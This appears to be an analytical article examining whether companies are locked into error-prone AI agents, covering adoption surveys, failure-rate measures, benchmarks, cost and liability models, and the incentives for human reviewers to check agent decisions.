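# Competitive lock-in of AI agents in companies despite known failure rates

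## AI agents in companies and the argument about lock-in

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using software tools, with limited human direction. Companies use agents to answer customers, process invoices, write software and run internal help desks, even though the agents get some of this work wrong. One explanation is that competition leaves companies little choice. According to this argument, companies then lose the staff and skills they would need to work without agents, and whole societies will find it hard to withdraw far more dangerous AI systems for the same reasons. The other explanation is that an agent is an ordinary investment, which a company keeps only as long as it is profitable.

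### What an agent does, and for whom

An online shop might use a customer-service agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid. The agent reads the message, finds the order in the shop's database and compares the date and price with the refund policy. It then refunds the customer through the payment system, refuses the refund, or passes the case to a member of staff, and it writes to the customer in each case. A simple chatbot could explain the refund policy just as well, but it could not issue the refund.

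Any of these steps can go wrong. The shop loses money if the agent pays someone who was owed nothing, and the customer loses money if the agent refuses a valid claim.

Four parties are involved. A model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the language model. A software vendor builds a customer-service product around the model. The deploying firm, here the shop, connects the product to its orders and payments and decides how much the agent may pay out. The customer chooses the shop and uses whatever agent it has deployed. Sometimes one company fills two of these roles. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey of AI in business, 32% of respondents said their organizations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding agents.

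Deployment means using an agent for a company's real tasks. The shop is running a pilot when it tests its agent on last year's complaints, and it has deployed the agent once real customers' refunds depend on it.

### How far deployment has gone

In the two weeks to November 1, 2026, 25.0% of US businesses used AI of some kind, up from 17.3% a year earlier, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's table of US Census Bureau figures. The Bureau is a government agency with nothing to sell, and its survey goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). Among firms with 250 or more employees, the share averaged 40.7% over the six surveys to early October. Since then, because of an executive order, the form has asked about "Super Intelligence", formerly AI, but the overall figure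 has hardly changed. Britain's official statistics office, ONS, reports about 35% for businesses with ten or more staff in June 2026.

These official figures include far more than agents. The Census question covers AI used in any business function, so a bakery that drafts its newsletter with a chatbot counts as a user.

The usual source on agents in large firms is KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that runs its own quarterly survey and sells advice on AI. *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* (Blake, 2026) reports that 62% of companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue were deploying or developing agents in the third quarter of 2026, up from 53% the quarter before. These figures include companies that were still developing agents. The 53% combines three answers from KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026): 29% of respondents were scaling agents across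 several functions, 18% were coordinating multiple agents across workflows, and 6% were developing or implementing multi-agent systems. Another 35% were still running pilots.

KPMG's second-quarter survey covered 204 US business leaders. If the next sample was no larger, a nine-point rise is just within the range that chance alone could produce, so the 62% supports "more than half of very large companies" but is weak evidence of a surge. McKinsey, which also sells advice on AI, surveyed a larger and more mixed group in May and June 2026 and got a lower number. Its 1,719 respondents worked at all levels of their organizations (Tinkoff et al.). At organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said they were scaling agents in at least one function. At smaller organizations, 22% said so, the same share as the year before.

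Averaging these percentages would be a mistake. *AI adoption in 2026*, an investor's comparison of such measures, points out that a survey of managers around the world and a representative survey of US businesses describe different populations, so their results can differ without either being wrong (Benaich, 2026).

Agents that act without anyone's approval are much rarer. The consultancy Bain surveyed 951 companies in 2026 and found that 7% ran fully autonomous agents in live use. In the most common arrangement, at 38%, a person had to approve the agent's actions. Another 32% let the agent act within set limits and hand over cases it could not handle confidently. In the shop, the first kind of agent would pay every refund itself, the second would draft refunds for a clerk to approve, and the third would pay routine claims and send unusual ones to the clerk. Bain sells advice on automation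 and so has an interest in finding a higher number, which makes the low one somewhat easier to believe.

IBM, which sells AI systems, reported a higher figure from a survey of 1,667 senior executives that it ran with the research firm Oxford Economics. According to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*, 48% said agents can start and complete tasks that span workflows. This does not contradict Bain's 7%, because it describes how much of a job an agent can cover, not whether a person signs off on the result.

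The returns look limited compared with this activity. Only 37% of respondents to the McKinsey survey attributed any effect on their organization's operating profit to AI, about the same share as in 2025, although more respondents were now using AI at scale. The figure covers all AI, not only agents, and is based on what respondents believe. The other 63% are not necessarily losing money on AI. A refund agent, for example, can save a service department a significant amount without noticeably changing the whole company's profit.

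Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), economists with research funding and no AI product to sell, found something similar in *Firm Data on AI*. They surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives at firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years.

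So adoption is running ahead of measured returns. Competition between rivals would produce that pattern, but so would investment that takes years to pay off. Expectations of a return have not changed much. KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026), published in January, found that 59% of business leaders expected a measurable return within twelve months. Blake reports the same figure from the third-quarter survey, also for the following twelve months.

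### The argument in five premises

The argument about lock-in is a chain, and its links are of quite different kinds.

1. Firms deploy agents that they know often fail. The shop's managers have seen the test results, or the complaints, and they keep the refund agent running. The word "know" is essential here. A firm that never measured its agent's errors has a problem that measurement might fix, whatever its competitors are doing.
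2. Rivalry, and not only expected profit, makes them do it. To test this one would ask whether the shop would still deploy the agent if no other shop did. If it would, because the agent saves more in wages than it loses in wrong refunds, rivalry explains nothing. The premise needs shops that would prefer to wait and feel that they cannot.
3. Leaving costs more than entering did. Removing any working system costs something, so the premise has to claim more than that. If the shop spent $100,000 on installing its agent, getting refunds handled properly without the agent must cost more than $100,000.
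4. Cutting staff raises that cost over time. In the first month the shop can hand refunds back to the clerks who used to deal with them. Two years after it has let them go, it must hire strangers and train them, possibly with nobody left who remembers how the awkward cases went.
5. The same forces will hinder the withdrawal of more dangerous systems. Here the argument moves from one firm's refund desk to a society that wants to stop using an AI system because of the harm it could do.

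The last step of the argument is the largest leap, because the first four premises concern a firm that decides for itself, while withdrawing a dangerous system might involve a government, the developer and thousands of firms at once. If a government orders every firm to switch off its agents on the same day, no firm falls behind its domestic rivals by complying, though pressure from rivals abroad could remain. The order would not bring back clerks who left two years ago. The loss of staff and skill therefore applies to the dangerous case more directly than rivalry does.

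Parts of the argument can also hold without the rest. Even if firms deploy agents purely for profit, with no thought of their rivals, they could still end up unable to work without the agents, and the warning about dependence would stand. But if it turns out to be easy to stop using agents, the problem is only waste, because firms would run bad agents for a while, lose some money and stop.

### Two kinds of lock-in and three kinds of removal

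People use "lock-in" for two problems. Vendor lock-in means a company has trouble switching from one AI supplier or model to another. For example, a shop's vendor might double its price when the shop's refund rules and customer records are stored in that vendor's format. Technology lock-in means a company has trouble doing the work without AI at all. A shop has this problem if none of its employees can still judge a disputed refund and its old software no longer runs.

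A shop can easily depend on AI agents without depending on any one supplier. It might be able to replace the model behind its agent in a day but still be unable to handle one Monday's complaints by hand. Easy switching may even deepen its dependence on agents, because a shop that can always find another supplier has less reason to keep clerks in reserve. Bain similarly argues that adding AI to a process full of needless handoffs and approvals "locks it in" and makes it much more expensive to undo. This is a consultancy's judgment, not backed by measurement, but it describes a plausible route to technology lock-in.

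If one developer's model turns out to be unsafe and a safe one can do the same work, users only need to switch models, and vendor lock-in is the obstacle. If every model that capable is unsafe, switching suppliers does not remove the danger.

The ways of taking an agent out of use need the same care. Suppose the refund agent starts paying some customers twice.

- Suspension is switching the system off for a time, with the intention of restoring it. The shop stops the agent on Friday, clerks take over, and the agent is back on Tuesday with the fault repaired.
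- Replacement is removing one AI system and giving its work to another. The shop cancels the contract and installs a competitor's agent.
- Withdrawal is removing the system and returning its work to people or older software, or stopping the work. The shop goes back to clerks, or abolishes discretionary refunds.

"Rollback" can mean taking a deployed agent out of live use either for repair or for good, so a count of rollbacks does not show which happened. A firm that has replaced three agents in a year has shown that it can leave a vendor, but not that it could manage without AI. Even a suspension of a few days tests that better, because work such as refunds must be handled another way or pile up. A suspension may also be slow to carry out. Most organizations would need several business days or longer to pause their AI use if its costs exceeded approved limits, according to Deloitte's *North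 American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026).

### The case that deployment is sensible and reversible

People who run agents in companies tend to describe ordinary trial and error rather than lock-in. They try agents, measure them, keep the good ones and shut down the rest. Lazzaro (2026) interviewed executives at four such companies for *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*. Salesforce, a software vendor that also uses its own agents internally, cut them from hundreds to a few that it strongly believed would bring specific benefits. "We chased too much all at once and didn't have enough focus," said Andy White, the senior vice president in charge. The mining company Freeport-McMoRan set performance measures for each process it gave to agents. It ran about $500 million of invoices for a single product line through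 them over six months, saw significant savings, and only then planned to extend them to other lines.

On this view, a company can reasonably use an agent that is known to make errors. Clerks make mistakes too, and a shop can accept some wrong refunds if the agent is cheap and quick enough. A dissatisfied company can also leave its supplier and buy elsewhere or, like the 32% in McKinsey's survey, build its own software.

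Employment figures also support this side. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) cites a Census supplement from the winter of 2025–26 in which 2.0% of businesses said AI had reduced their employment over the previous six months, 2.3% said AI had increased it, and 95.7% reported no change. If so few firms have cut staff because of AI, most still employ the people who could take the work back. Among McKinsey's respondents at organizations that use AI, a larger share, 14%, said AI had contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year. That was less than half the 32% who had expected cuts a year earlier. But 39% now expect cuts in the coming year, so this evidence could soon be out of date.

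The claim that firms drop what does not pay has weaker support. Lazzaro chose companies that ranked highest for their use of agents, and two of the four, Salesforce and Adobe, build agents into the products they sell. Salesforce's cut also narrowed its efforts rather than ending them, since by White's account agents are at work in every department. In IBM's broader survey, 96% of the respondents IBM classed as getting high impact from AI reported cutting or ending spending on projects that fall short. Among everyone else, only 46% did.

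## What a known failure rate is

People cite 40%, 61%, 74% and 95% as failure rates for AI in companies, but each figure measures something different. The first premise of the lock-in argument, that firms deploy agents they know often fail, can therefore be true on one measure and false on another.

### Four measures of failure

The task error rate is the share of tasks an agent gets wrong or leaves unfinished. Inconsistency is how often an agent that gets a task right on one try gets it wrong on another. A customer-facing failure is an error that the company's checks miss and that affects a customer. The project failure rate is the share of a company's AI projects that are canceled or miss their business goal, whatever the agent's task error rate.

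Two hypothetical online shops each receive 10,000 refund requests a month. The first shop lets its agent pay or refuse refunds on its own. The agent gets 4% of the requests wrong, nearly all of them of one kind, and all 400 mistakes reach customers. Its licence costs more than the clerks' time it saves, so the shop cancels the project. The second shop's agent only drafts decisions for a clerk to approve. It gets 30% of its drafts wrong and often decides the same request differently on a second try. But the clerks catch all but 50 of the 3,000 bad drafts, and they now spend half as long on refunds, which was the project's goal.

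| | Agent acts alone | Agent drafts for a clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Task error rate | 4% | 30% |
| Requests decided differently on a second try | 1% | 20% |
| Wrong decisions that reach customers | 400 a month | 50 a month |
| Project | Cancelled | Met its goal |

Accurate figures could support a critic who calls either agent a failure or a vendor who calls either one a success.

### How small errors add up in long tasks

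A refund might take an agent five steps, while closing a month's accounts might take fifty. Suppose that each step goes right with probability $p$, that steps fail independently, and that a single error spoils the result. A task of $n$ steps then succeeds with probability $p^n$. At 99% reliability per step, the agent would complete the refund correctly about 95% of the time, but would close the accounts correctly only about 61% of the time ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$). To close the accounts correctly 95% of the time, it would have to get about 99.9% of steps right.

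This calculation is popular and correct, but real agents seldom meet its assumptions. For example, an agent can notice and repair a mistake. If it errs at a share $e$ of steps and repairs a share $r$ of those errors, it completes an $n$-step task with probability $(1 - e(1 - r))^n$. An agent that errs at 1% of steps and repairs 80% of its errors completes the fifty-step task 90% of the time. An agent that errs at 2% of steps but repairs 90% of its errors does equally well.

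Recovery helps more with some kinds of error than others. According to Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary of reliability tests on AI agents, most models handle genuine technical faults well, but some remain sensitive to superficial rewording of their instructions. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations of safety rules. That makes sense, because an agent that refunds $80 when the policy allowed $60 gets an ordinary confirmation, and nothing prompts it to check. When a payment system times out, by contrast, the agent gets an error message and can try again.

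Errors can also be correlated. Suppose that 1% of tasks contain something that makes the agent fail at every step, and that it handles all other tasks perfectly. Its average reliability per step is 99%, but it completes 99% of its fifty-step tasks, instead of the 61% it would complete if errors were independent. For a given average, more tasks are free of errors when the errors are clustered, but retrying won't help with the tasks that fail.

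In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how strongly errors cluster. They wrote 136 families of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and asked 18 models each question six times. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or sixteen correct answers out of sixteen. The same five models averaged 86% by that standard.

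GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18, scored 97.8% on one try and 92.4% on the stricter measure. If its errors had been independent, it would have got sixteen out of sixteen only 70% of the time. Most of the difference is due to Astra's consistency when the same question was repeated. It was right four times out of four on 97.5% of questions, almost as many as on one try. Across the different questions in a family, the leading models' errors were close to independent. An agent with this pattern would treat the same complaint the same way every day, but its success with a complaint about a cracked kettle would be a poor guide to how it handles a slightly different one about a toaster.

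Weaker models were less consistent. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, scored 68.7% on one try but 18.6% on the stricter measure. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and the rest came from questions that it got right only some of the time.

Different models also tended to fail on the same questions. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version had 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three versions had 11 in total. This matters to a shop that has a second model check the first one's refunds. If each model misses 5% of bad refunds and their misses are independent, only 0.25% get past both. If they miss the same ones, 5% still get through.

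These scores don't transfer directly to agents, because the models answered single questions without tools. Kelly and colleagues also chose starting questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the scores understate how well models do on easy questions in general. Individual volunteers or staff who tried the starting questions got 90.8% of them right. Each person answered a question only once, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

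### What benchmarks count as failure

In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on one test of real software problems and 29.3% on another, according to The Decoder. The higher score was on SWE-Bench Pro, which sets tasks from public code repositories. The lower one was on FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter standard, which is whether the project's maintainer would accept the change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with a checklist that the maintainers wrote. The checklist covers whether the change works, breaks nothing else, is tidy and follows the project's conventions, so code that works can still fail.

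Scores on FrontierCode are rising fast. Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model, scored 13.4% on the first version, less than half of Fable 5's 29.3%. Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's November comparison, at 49.1%. The new version is a different test, so the difference between 29.3% and 49.1% doesn't measure progress. But the best coding agent in that comparison still fell short of the maintainers' standard on about half the tasks.

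Benchmarks of office work give even lower scores. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reports a test by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, with 1,490 assignments from professionals in 55 industries. The best system, OpenAI's Codex running on GPT-5.5, completed 26.2%. On the hardest assignments it completed 8.6%, and the average across all systems was 2.6%.

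The headline describes the test accurately but is a poor guide to how agents would perform at a refund desk. The test's assignments included legal filings and financial models, and would take a person hours to weeks. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the paper behind the test, describes automated grading against fixed criteria. PYMNTS notes that agents got no partial credit, so a financial model with one serious mistake counted the same as no financial model. GPT-5.5 is also several releases behind GPT-6.2 Astra, which Kelly and colleagues tested in the autumn.

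*SQBench* (2026) reports similar results for 60 demanding workflow tasks. Mean pass rates ranged from 13.8% in finance to 21.7% in public administration. Of the three task types, quantitative audits had the lowest mean pass rate, at 10.7%. These figures are averages over 27 agent configurations, including weak ones, so a firm that picked the best configuration could expect to do better. Each combination of industry and task type had only five tasks, too few to conclude that finance is harder than public administration.

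*Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) describes ThinkingBox-Bench, the customer service benchmark that most closely matches the shop. It has 516 support tasks in areas such as online retail, car insurance and hotel bookings, with a simulated customer who supplies private details. An agent passes only if the company's records end up exactly as they should, so it fails if it makes the right decision but enters it in a nonstandard form. A shop might not care about the form, or might care a great deal if its accounting software reads that field.

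Other benchmarks define success differently. According to *ShellBench* (2026), agents in TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm with 175 tasks, earn points for reaching checkpoints. AutomationBench has 600 business workflows containing misleading records and scores only the final state of the data. APEX-Agents, which has 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law, includes a score for succeeding on all eight tries at a task. An agent with an independent 90% chance of success on each try would pass all eight only 43% of the time. The same work could therefore look quite good, mediocre or poor, depending on the scoring method.

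Agents have improved more steadily at operating ordinary computer software. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of that skill, compared with 65.7% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The error rate fell by a fifth, and the average time per task fell from 75 minutes to about 40. Consistency may be improving more slowly than accuracy. In the Princeton tests, accuracy climbed steadily over 24 months of model development, but overall reliability improved only slightly.

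### Failures that reach customers

Benchmarks cannot measure how many errors get past a firm's own checks. The news site VentureBeat has asked companies about this in a series of surveys. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports the August results, from 140 respondents. Among those whose organizations test AI before release, 61% said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a customer-facing failure in the previous twelve months.

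The 61% figure is a share of firms, so it is a weak guide to how often any agent fails. A firm with one bad incident in a million conversations counts the same as a firm with one every hour. Firms that release more agents also have more chances to end up in the 61%. A firm that released ten agents, each with an independent 9% chance of such an incident, would have a 61% chance of at least one.

There is also no good evidence that things got worse over the summer. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports 50% for an earlier group of 157 enterprises, and Renascence, a site that summarized the July results, reports 49% of 108. But the July figure is a share of all organizations surveyed, as TheNote's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* makes clear, while the August figure of 61% excludes organizations that do no testing. If four in five August respondents did test, 61% of them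 would be about 49% of all respondents, the same as in July.

VentureBeat also asked whether firms let agents change live software or systems based on automated tests, without human review. In July, 75% of respondents at organizations with autonomous agents said they allowed this for some changes or were building towards it within a year. In August, 56% said the same. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

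The August group included more people with the final say on AI purchases, 53% against 44%, but that does not explain the fall, because the share dropped even further among those decision-makers alone, from 88% to 61%. A bigger problem is that the respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and each month's group was different. Opinion in this series also swings a lot. According to TheNote, the share of organizations that fully trusted automated tests nearly tripled between June and July, so a one-month fall could easily reverse too.

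The June survey gives the strongest support for the first premise. Only 5% of respondents fully trusted automated tests, yet 66% already let low-risk agents make changes based on those tests alone or were working towards it. These firms were loosening human control even though they knew their tests missed things. Still, a firm can sensibly rely on an imperfect test when little is at stake, and the August answers suggest more caution. So does a survey by the communications company Sinch, in which 74% of enterprises had rolled back customer-service agents, according to BriefGlance's *74% of Enterprises Roll Back AI Customer Agents Due to Governance Failures*.

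### Where the 95% and the 40% come from

The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail comes from a July 2025 report by Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab. The number has at least three meanings. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) reports it as the share of organizations that see no business return from generative AI, but the passage it quotes from the report is about pilots: "Just 5% of integrated AI pilots are extracting millions in value". By that measure, a pilot that saved $200,000 would fall in the other 95%.

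*State of AI Report by MIT*, a summary by Rossman Partners, uses the third meaning. It reports that 60% of organizations had evaluated an AI system built for business use, 20% had piloted one and 5% had one in live use. The other 95% are mostly organizations that never ran a pilot. Of those that ran one, a quarter reached live use. By comparison, more than 80% of organizations had piloted general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and about 40% had deployed them.

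None of these is a task error rate. Fortune (2025) highlighted how companies ran their projects. Those that bought AI tools succeeded more often than those that built their own, and startups, which have fewer entrenched procedures to work around, were more likely to see a return. The report also predates the current models by more than a year. It is fair evidence that many companies had trouble making money from AI in early 2025, but it doesn't show how often an agent gets a refund wrong in late 2026.

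The 40% figure comes from a June 2025 press release, in which the research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. Gartner did not explain how it reached that number. In the release's only survey, a poll of 3,412 people at a webinar, 19% said their organizations had made significant investments in agents and 42% said conservative ones. Nobody can derive a cancellation rate from those answers. The deadline is still a year away, so nobody can check the forecast yet.

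Gartner expected the cancellations to come from rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls, so an agent that made no errors could still be cancelled for costing too much. The release also gives no comparison with ordinary software projects, so even if the 40% figure is right, it won't show that agent projects are cancelled unusually often. Hale (2026), in *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'*, reports that over half of firms have abandoned AI projects over unclear goals. This figure counts firms rather than projects, so it would include a firm that dropped one project out of twenty for that reason.

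Such figures are evidence against the first premise, even though people often cite them to show that companies are reckless with AI. A company that cancels a failing project has not kept a failing agent in use.

### What a firm can know about its own agent

A firm's error rate on its own tasks can differ from the published average. In the example of the kettle with the cracked lid, the agent works from text if the customer describes the crack, but has to judge an image if the customer sends a photo. About 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* were errors of visual perception. On the stricter, sixteen-answer measure, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on text questions and 64% to 89% on questions with images. Two shops using the same agent could therefore get quite different error rates if only one of them asks for photos.

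*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying agents reliably in companies, adds that most benchmarks of professional work measure whether an agent gets the work done and how well. They often leave out cost and consistency, which a firm needs to know to predict how the agent will affect its business.

The shop can estimate its own task error rate by running the agent on old requests whose right answers it already knows. This takes many cases, because an agent that gets 1% of requests wrong still has about a one-in-twenty chance of handling 300 of them without a mistake. The error rate on new requests may also differ from the rate on old ones, particularly if the model is sensitive to how customers phrase things.

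Checking live work is better, but only about a quarter of enterprises in VentureBeat's June survey ran real-time quality checks. A firm that neither runs such checks nor reviews a sample afterwards has to rely on complaints. These are a skewed sample of the agent's errors, because customers may complain when it refuses a valid claim but have no reason to when it pays them too much.

Even a firm that knows its error rate may not know which cases its agent will get wrong. In the Princeton tests, recent models had become better at estimating how often they were right overall, but not reliably better at predicting which tasks they would fail, and on some benchmarks they had become worse at it. The shop might correctly expect 400 wrong refunds a month, but the agent might not be able to pick out those 400 for a clerk to check.

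The surveys therefore support a weaker premise than the one in the argument. Many firms know that an agent of theirs has failed a customer, but there is little sign that they know how often it happens. A firm needs a measured error rate, such as 4%, rather than just the memory of a bad week, to work out what the errors cost and decide whether the agent is worth keeping.

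## When an error-prone agent is worth deploying

To decide whether to keep an agent that gets 12% of refund requests wrong, a shop also needs to know what a wrong refund costs and what it would pay a clerk, who makes mistakes too. The agent may be cheaper despite its error rate. If so, deploying it is an ordinary business decision that doesn't need to be explained by pressure from rivals or by lock-in.

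### The cost of a task, mistakes included

The expected cost of a task is

$$C = r + v + uL$$

where $r$ is the running cost, $v$ is the cost of reviewing the result, $u$ is the chance that an error gets through uncaught, and $L$ is the loss that such an error causes. The same sum works for a person, with wages as the running cost.

Suppose a clerk costs $6 per request and gets 2% of requests wrong, while an agent costs $0.50 and gets 12% wrong, and nobody reviews either one's work. If an error costs $50, the clerk's expected cost is $7.00 per request ($6 + 0.02 × $50) and the agent's is $6.50 ($0.50 + 0.12 × $50). The agent makes six times as many mistakes but is still cheaper, because it saves $5.50 in running costs and adds $5.00 in losses. If an error costs more than $55, the clerk is cheaper.

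The highest error rate the shop should accept from the agent is therefore 2% plus $5.50 divided by the loss per error. That comes to 13% when an error costs $50, but only 3.1% when it costs $500. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) derives a similar threshold for choosing between an agent and a chat assistant. When an error costs $5, any error rate is acceptable, because even an agent that got every request wrong would cost $5.50 per request, against $6.10 for the clerk. In that case, the shop shouldn't pay $6 to settle a $5 question and might as well grant every claim.

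Errors account for $6.00 of the agent's $6.50 cost, so choosing a cheaper model may raise the total. A model that cost twice as much to run but got only 10% of requests wrong would reduce the total to $6.00. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, assign a dollar cost to mistakes to compare cheap, error-prone models with expensive, accurate ones. On difficult mathematics questions, models that reason at length before answering were better value once a mistake cost more than one cent.

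Human review can reduce the expected cost much more. If a reviewer costs $1.50 per request and catches three quarters of the agent's errors, the expected cost falls to $3.50, half the clerk's cost. *READY or Not* therefore treats cost and reliability as properties of the agent and its human oversight together, not of the agent alone.

Expected cost is a poor guide when errors come all at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that a fault makes the agent decide all 10,000 requests wrongly. The expected loss is $5,000 a month, the same as from 100 scattered errors, but one such fault would cost $500,000, which could close a small shop. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) warns that copies of the same agent, within a firm and across firms, can make correlated mistakes that don't average out.

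### When customers pay for the mistakes

Now suppose customers bear half of each loss instead of the shop bearing all of it, perhaps because the agent refuses valid claims and some customers give up. The shop's break-even loss doubles to $110 per error. If an error costs $100, the shop loses only $50, so it deploys the agent even though the clerk would be cheaper for the shop and its customers together.

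| | Clerk | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| $50 loss, shop bears all of it: shop's cost | $7.00 | $6.50 |
| $100 loss, shop bears half: shop's cost | $7.00 | $6.50 |
| $100 loss: full cost, including customers' share | $8.00 | $12.50 |

The first two rows are identical, so a manager who looks only at the shop's own costs can't tell these situations apart. In the first situation, the shop sensibly tolerates errors. In the second, it saves $0.50 per request by making its customers $5.00 worse off. That $5.00 is an externality, a cost of the firm's decision that falls on others, so the firm ignores it. A monopoly would have the same reason to deploy the agent, so competition isn't needed to explain this kind of bad deployment either.

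Customers who notice the agent's errors may accept them in return for lower prices, as passengers of budget airlines accept worse service, or shop elsewhere if they feel cheated. Lost sales would then bring the cost of the errors back to the shop. But customers may not notice. Someone whose valid claim the agent refuses may just assume that the policy is strict. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) therefore counts an error's visibility among the factors that determine its cost to a firm. Customers do seem to notice some of the difference in service. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a 2026 study of customer service by Wang and colleagues, in which AI made chats more efficient but substantially lowered customers' ratings.

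Shifting costs onto customers also gives a firm less reason to check its agent. At a loss of $30 per error, the $1.50 review prevents $2.70 in expected losses. But if customers bear half the loss, the review saves the shop only $1.35, which is less than it costs, so the shop saves money by skipping it. The shop is still right to deploy the agent, which would be cheaper than a clerk even when customers' losses are counted, but it should keep the review.

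### What liability law changes

If the law makes the shop compensate customers in full, its break-even loss returns to $55. The shop would then go back to clerks if an error costs $100, but keep the agent if it costs $50.

In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal made the airline pay for its chatbot's mistake. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that Moffatt could fly first and apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot, and saw no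 reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

The case also shows why liability may shift only part of the cost back to firms. The decision came fifteen months after Moffatt bought the first ticket, and the award covered the fare difference, interest and tribunal fees, but not his time. Few customers would pursue a claim that long over a kettle. If only one customer in ten recovers their half of the loss, the shop's share rises from 50% to 55%, and its break-even loss falls from $110 to $100, still far above the $55 at which the agent stops being worthwhile for the shop and its customers combined. Legal costs and bad publicity would give the shop more reason to be careful.

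Consumer groups can help by suing without waiting for an individual customer to claim. One did so in Germany over a medical company's chatbot that falsely described two doctors as specialists. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a law firm's commentary, reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the company responsible and barred the false claims, but allowed an appeal. Another German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defense that users can check for themselves, according to Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*

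Legislation has been less consistent. In 2025 California passed a law that bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault (DLA Piper, same commentary). That same year, the European Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability (*Insuring the Fallback*, 2026).

*The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law journal article, argues that companies should have to honor their chatbots' promises because otherwise they can shift the costs of cheap automation onto consumers. It also considers the objection that liability would discourage companies from experimenting. In the refund example, making companies repay customers' actual losses discourages only agents whose full cost exceeds a clerk's, as the rule intends. The objection is stronger if courts award more than customers lost,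 or if an agent gives customers something the firm can't charge for, such as an answer at 3 a.m.

### Why careful checking gets more expensive as agents improve

The $1.50 review is worth its price only if the reviewer actually checks. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) that paying reviewers to check becomes prohibitively expensive as AI grows more reliable.

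Suppose a clerk approves the agent's decisions. Checking a decision properly takes effort that the clerk values at $1, and it catches 75% of the agent's errors. The shop can't see whether the clerk checked. It can only find out later whether the decision was right, so it pays a bonus for each correct decision.

A clerk who approves everything unread still earns the bonus whenever the agent was right, which is 88% of the time at a 12% error rate. Checking raises this to 97%. The clerk therefore gains nine percentage points' worth of the bonus for $1 of effort, and will check only if the bonus is at least $11.11. In general, if the agent errs with probability $p$, a check catches a share $q$ of the errors, and the effort costs $k$, the bonus $B$ must satisfy

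$$B \geq \frac{k}{pq}$$

If the agent improves to a 1% error rate, approving everything unread earns the bonus 99% of the time and checking earns it 99.75% of the time, so the bonus has to be $133 to make checking worthwhile. At an error rate of 0.1%, it has to be $1,333, and the shop pays it on almost every request because almost every decision is correct.

This hardly matters for cheap errors. At a 1% error rate and a loss of $50 per error, a check prevents less than $0.40 in expected losses, so it isn't worth even $1 to the shop. The problem arises when errors are rare and expensive. If an error costs $5,000 at the same error rate, a check prevents $37.50 in expected losses, which easily justifies $1 of effort but not a $133 bonus.

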